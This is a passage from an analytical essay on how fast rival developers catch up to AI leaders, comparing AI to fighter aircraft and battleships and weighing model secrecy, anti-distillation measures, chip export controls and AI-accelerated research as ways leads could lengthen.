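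Followers have copied AI models in months, even though a frontier model is at least as complicated as a fighter and training one also takes experience that nobody has fully written down. This is consistent with Gilli and Gilli's theory, because the conditions that make a fighter hard to copy are mostly missing from AI. The leading developers already have the specialised equipment or can buy it, and engineers take their tacit knowledge with them when they change jobs. Tolerances are also looser in AI. A chatbot that gets some questions wrong can still be the best on the market, whereas three slightly raised screw heads can spoil an aircraft's stealth. A commenter on Kokotajlo's 2021 review made the related point that software turns ideas into working capability unusually cheaply.

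In these ways, AI in the early 2020s was more like battleships in 1906 than fighters in 2005. The order in which followers have caught up also fits this comparison. American companies that share suppliers and hire one another's staff have been closest to the leader, and Chinese companies with restricted access to chips have usually been further behind. But even the Chinese companies have lagged by months, whereas the lag in Gilli and Gilli's fighter case was well over a decade.

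They wrote in 2019 that artificial intelligence could complement human creativity and intuition but not replace them. AI may overturn this part of their theory. By 2026 AI models were finding original mathematical proofs and writing much of the leading laboratories' code. A follower that can use such a model may need fewer experienced engineers, which would make tacit knowledge a weaker barrier to catching up in fighter aircraft as well as in AI.

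### What could lengthen the leads

Most causes of short leads depend on choices that companies and governments could change. Selling access to models is the easiest to reverse. A company that keeps its best model to itself, as DeepMind did with Gopher, gives competitors nothing to test or distil, but it gives up revenue and cannot stop its engineers from leaving. If it publishes the model's results, as OpenAI did with its mathematics in October 2026, rivals learn at least that such a model is possible.

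Companies can also make copying harder while still selling access. CISA recommended that they share information about suspicious users and subtly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, argued in April that the abilities of distilled models might not hold up as companies got better at catching distillers. These measures would mainly affect developers that rely on distillation, so they might lengthen the Chinese lag without extending OpenAI's lead over Anthropic.

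Chip export controls have the same limit. Like Groves's attempt to corner the uranium supply, they could slow a follower by denying it the input that takes longest to replace. The Soviet Union got around Groves by finding ore in Germany, and China is replacing American chips with its own. But Groves had only one serious rival to hold back, whereas American controls don't slow the several American companies that can buy all the chips they can afford.

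AI that speeds up its developer's own research could have a much larger effect. METR found signs of such a speed-up at Anthropic in 2026. Suppose one company is two months ahead and its private AI then doubles the pace of its research, while its rival's pace stays the same. After a year, the rival would need 14 months to reach the point the leader has already reached. After two more years, it would be more than three years behind, about as far as the Soviet Union was with the fusion bomb by Bostrom's count.

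The result is very different if the rival gets an equally useful AI two months after the leader does. During those two months the leader makes four months' progress and the rival two, so the gap grows to four months' worth of work. Once the rival also moves at double speed, it can do that work in two months, so the lead is still two months.
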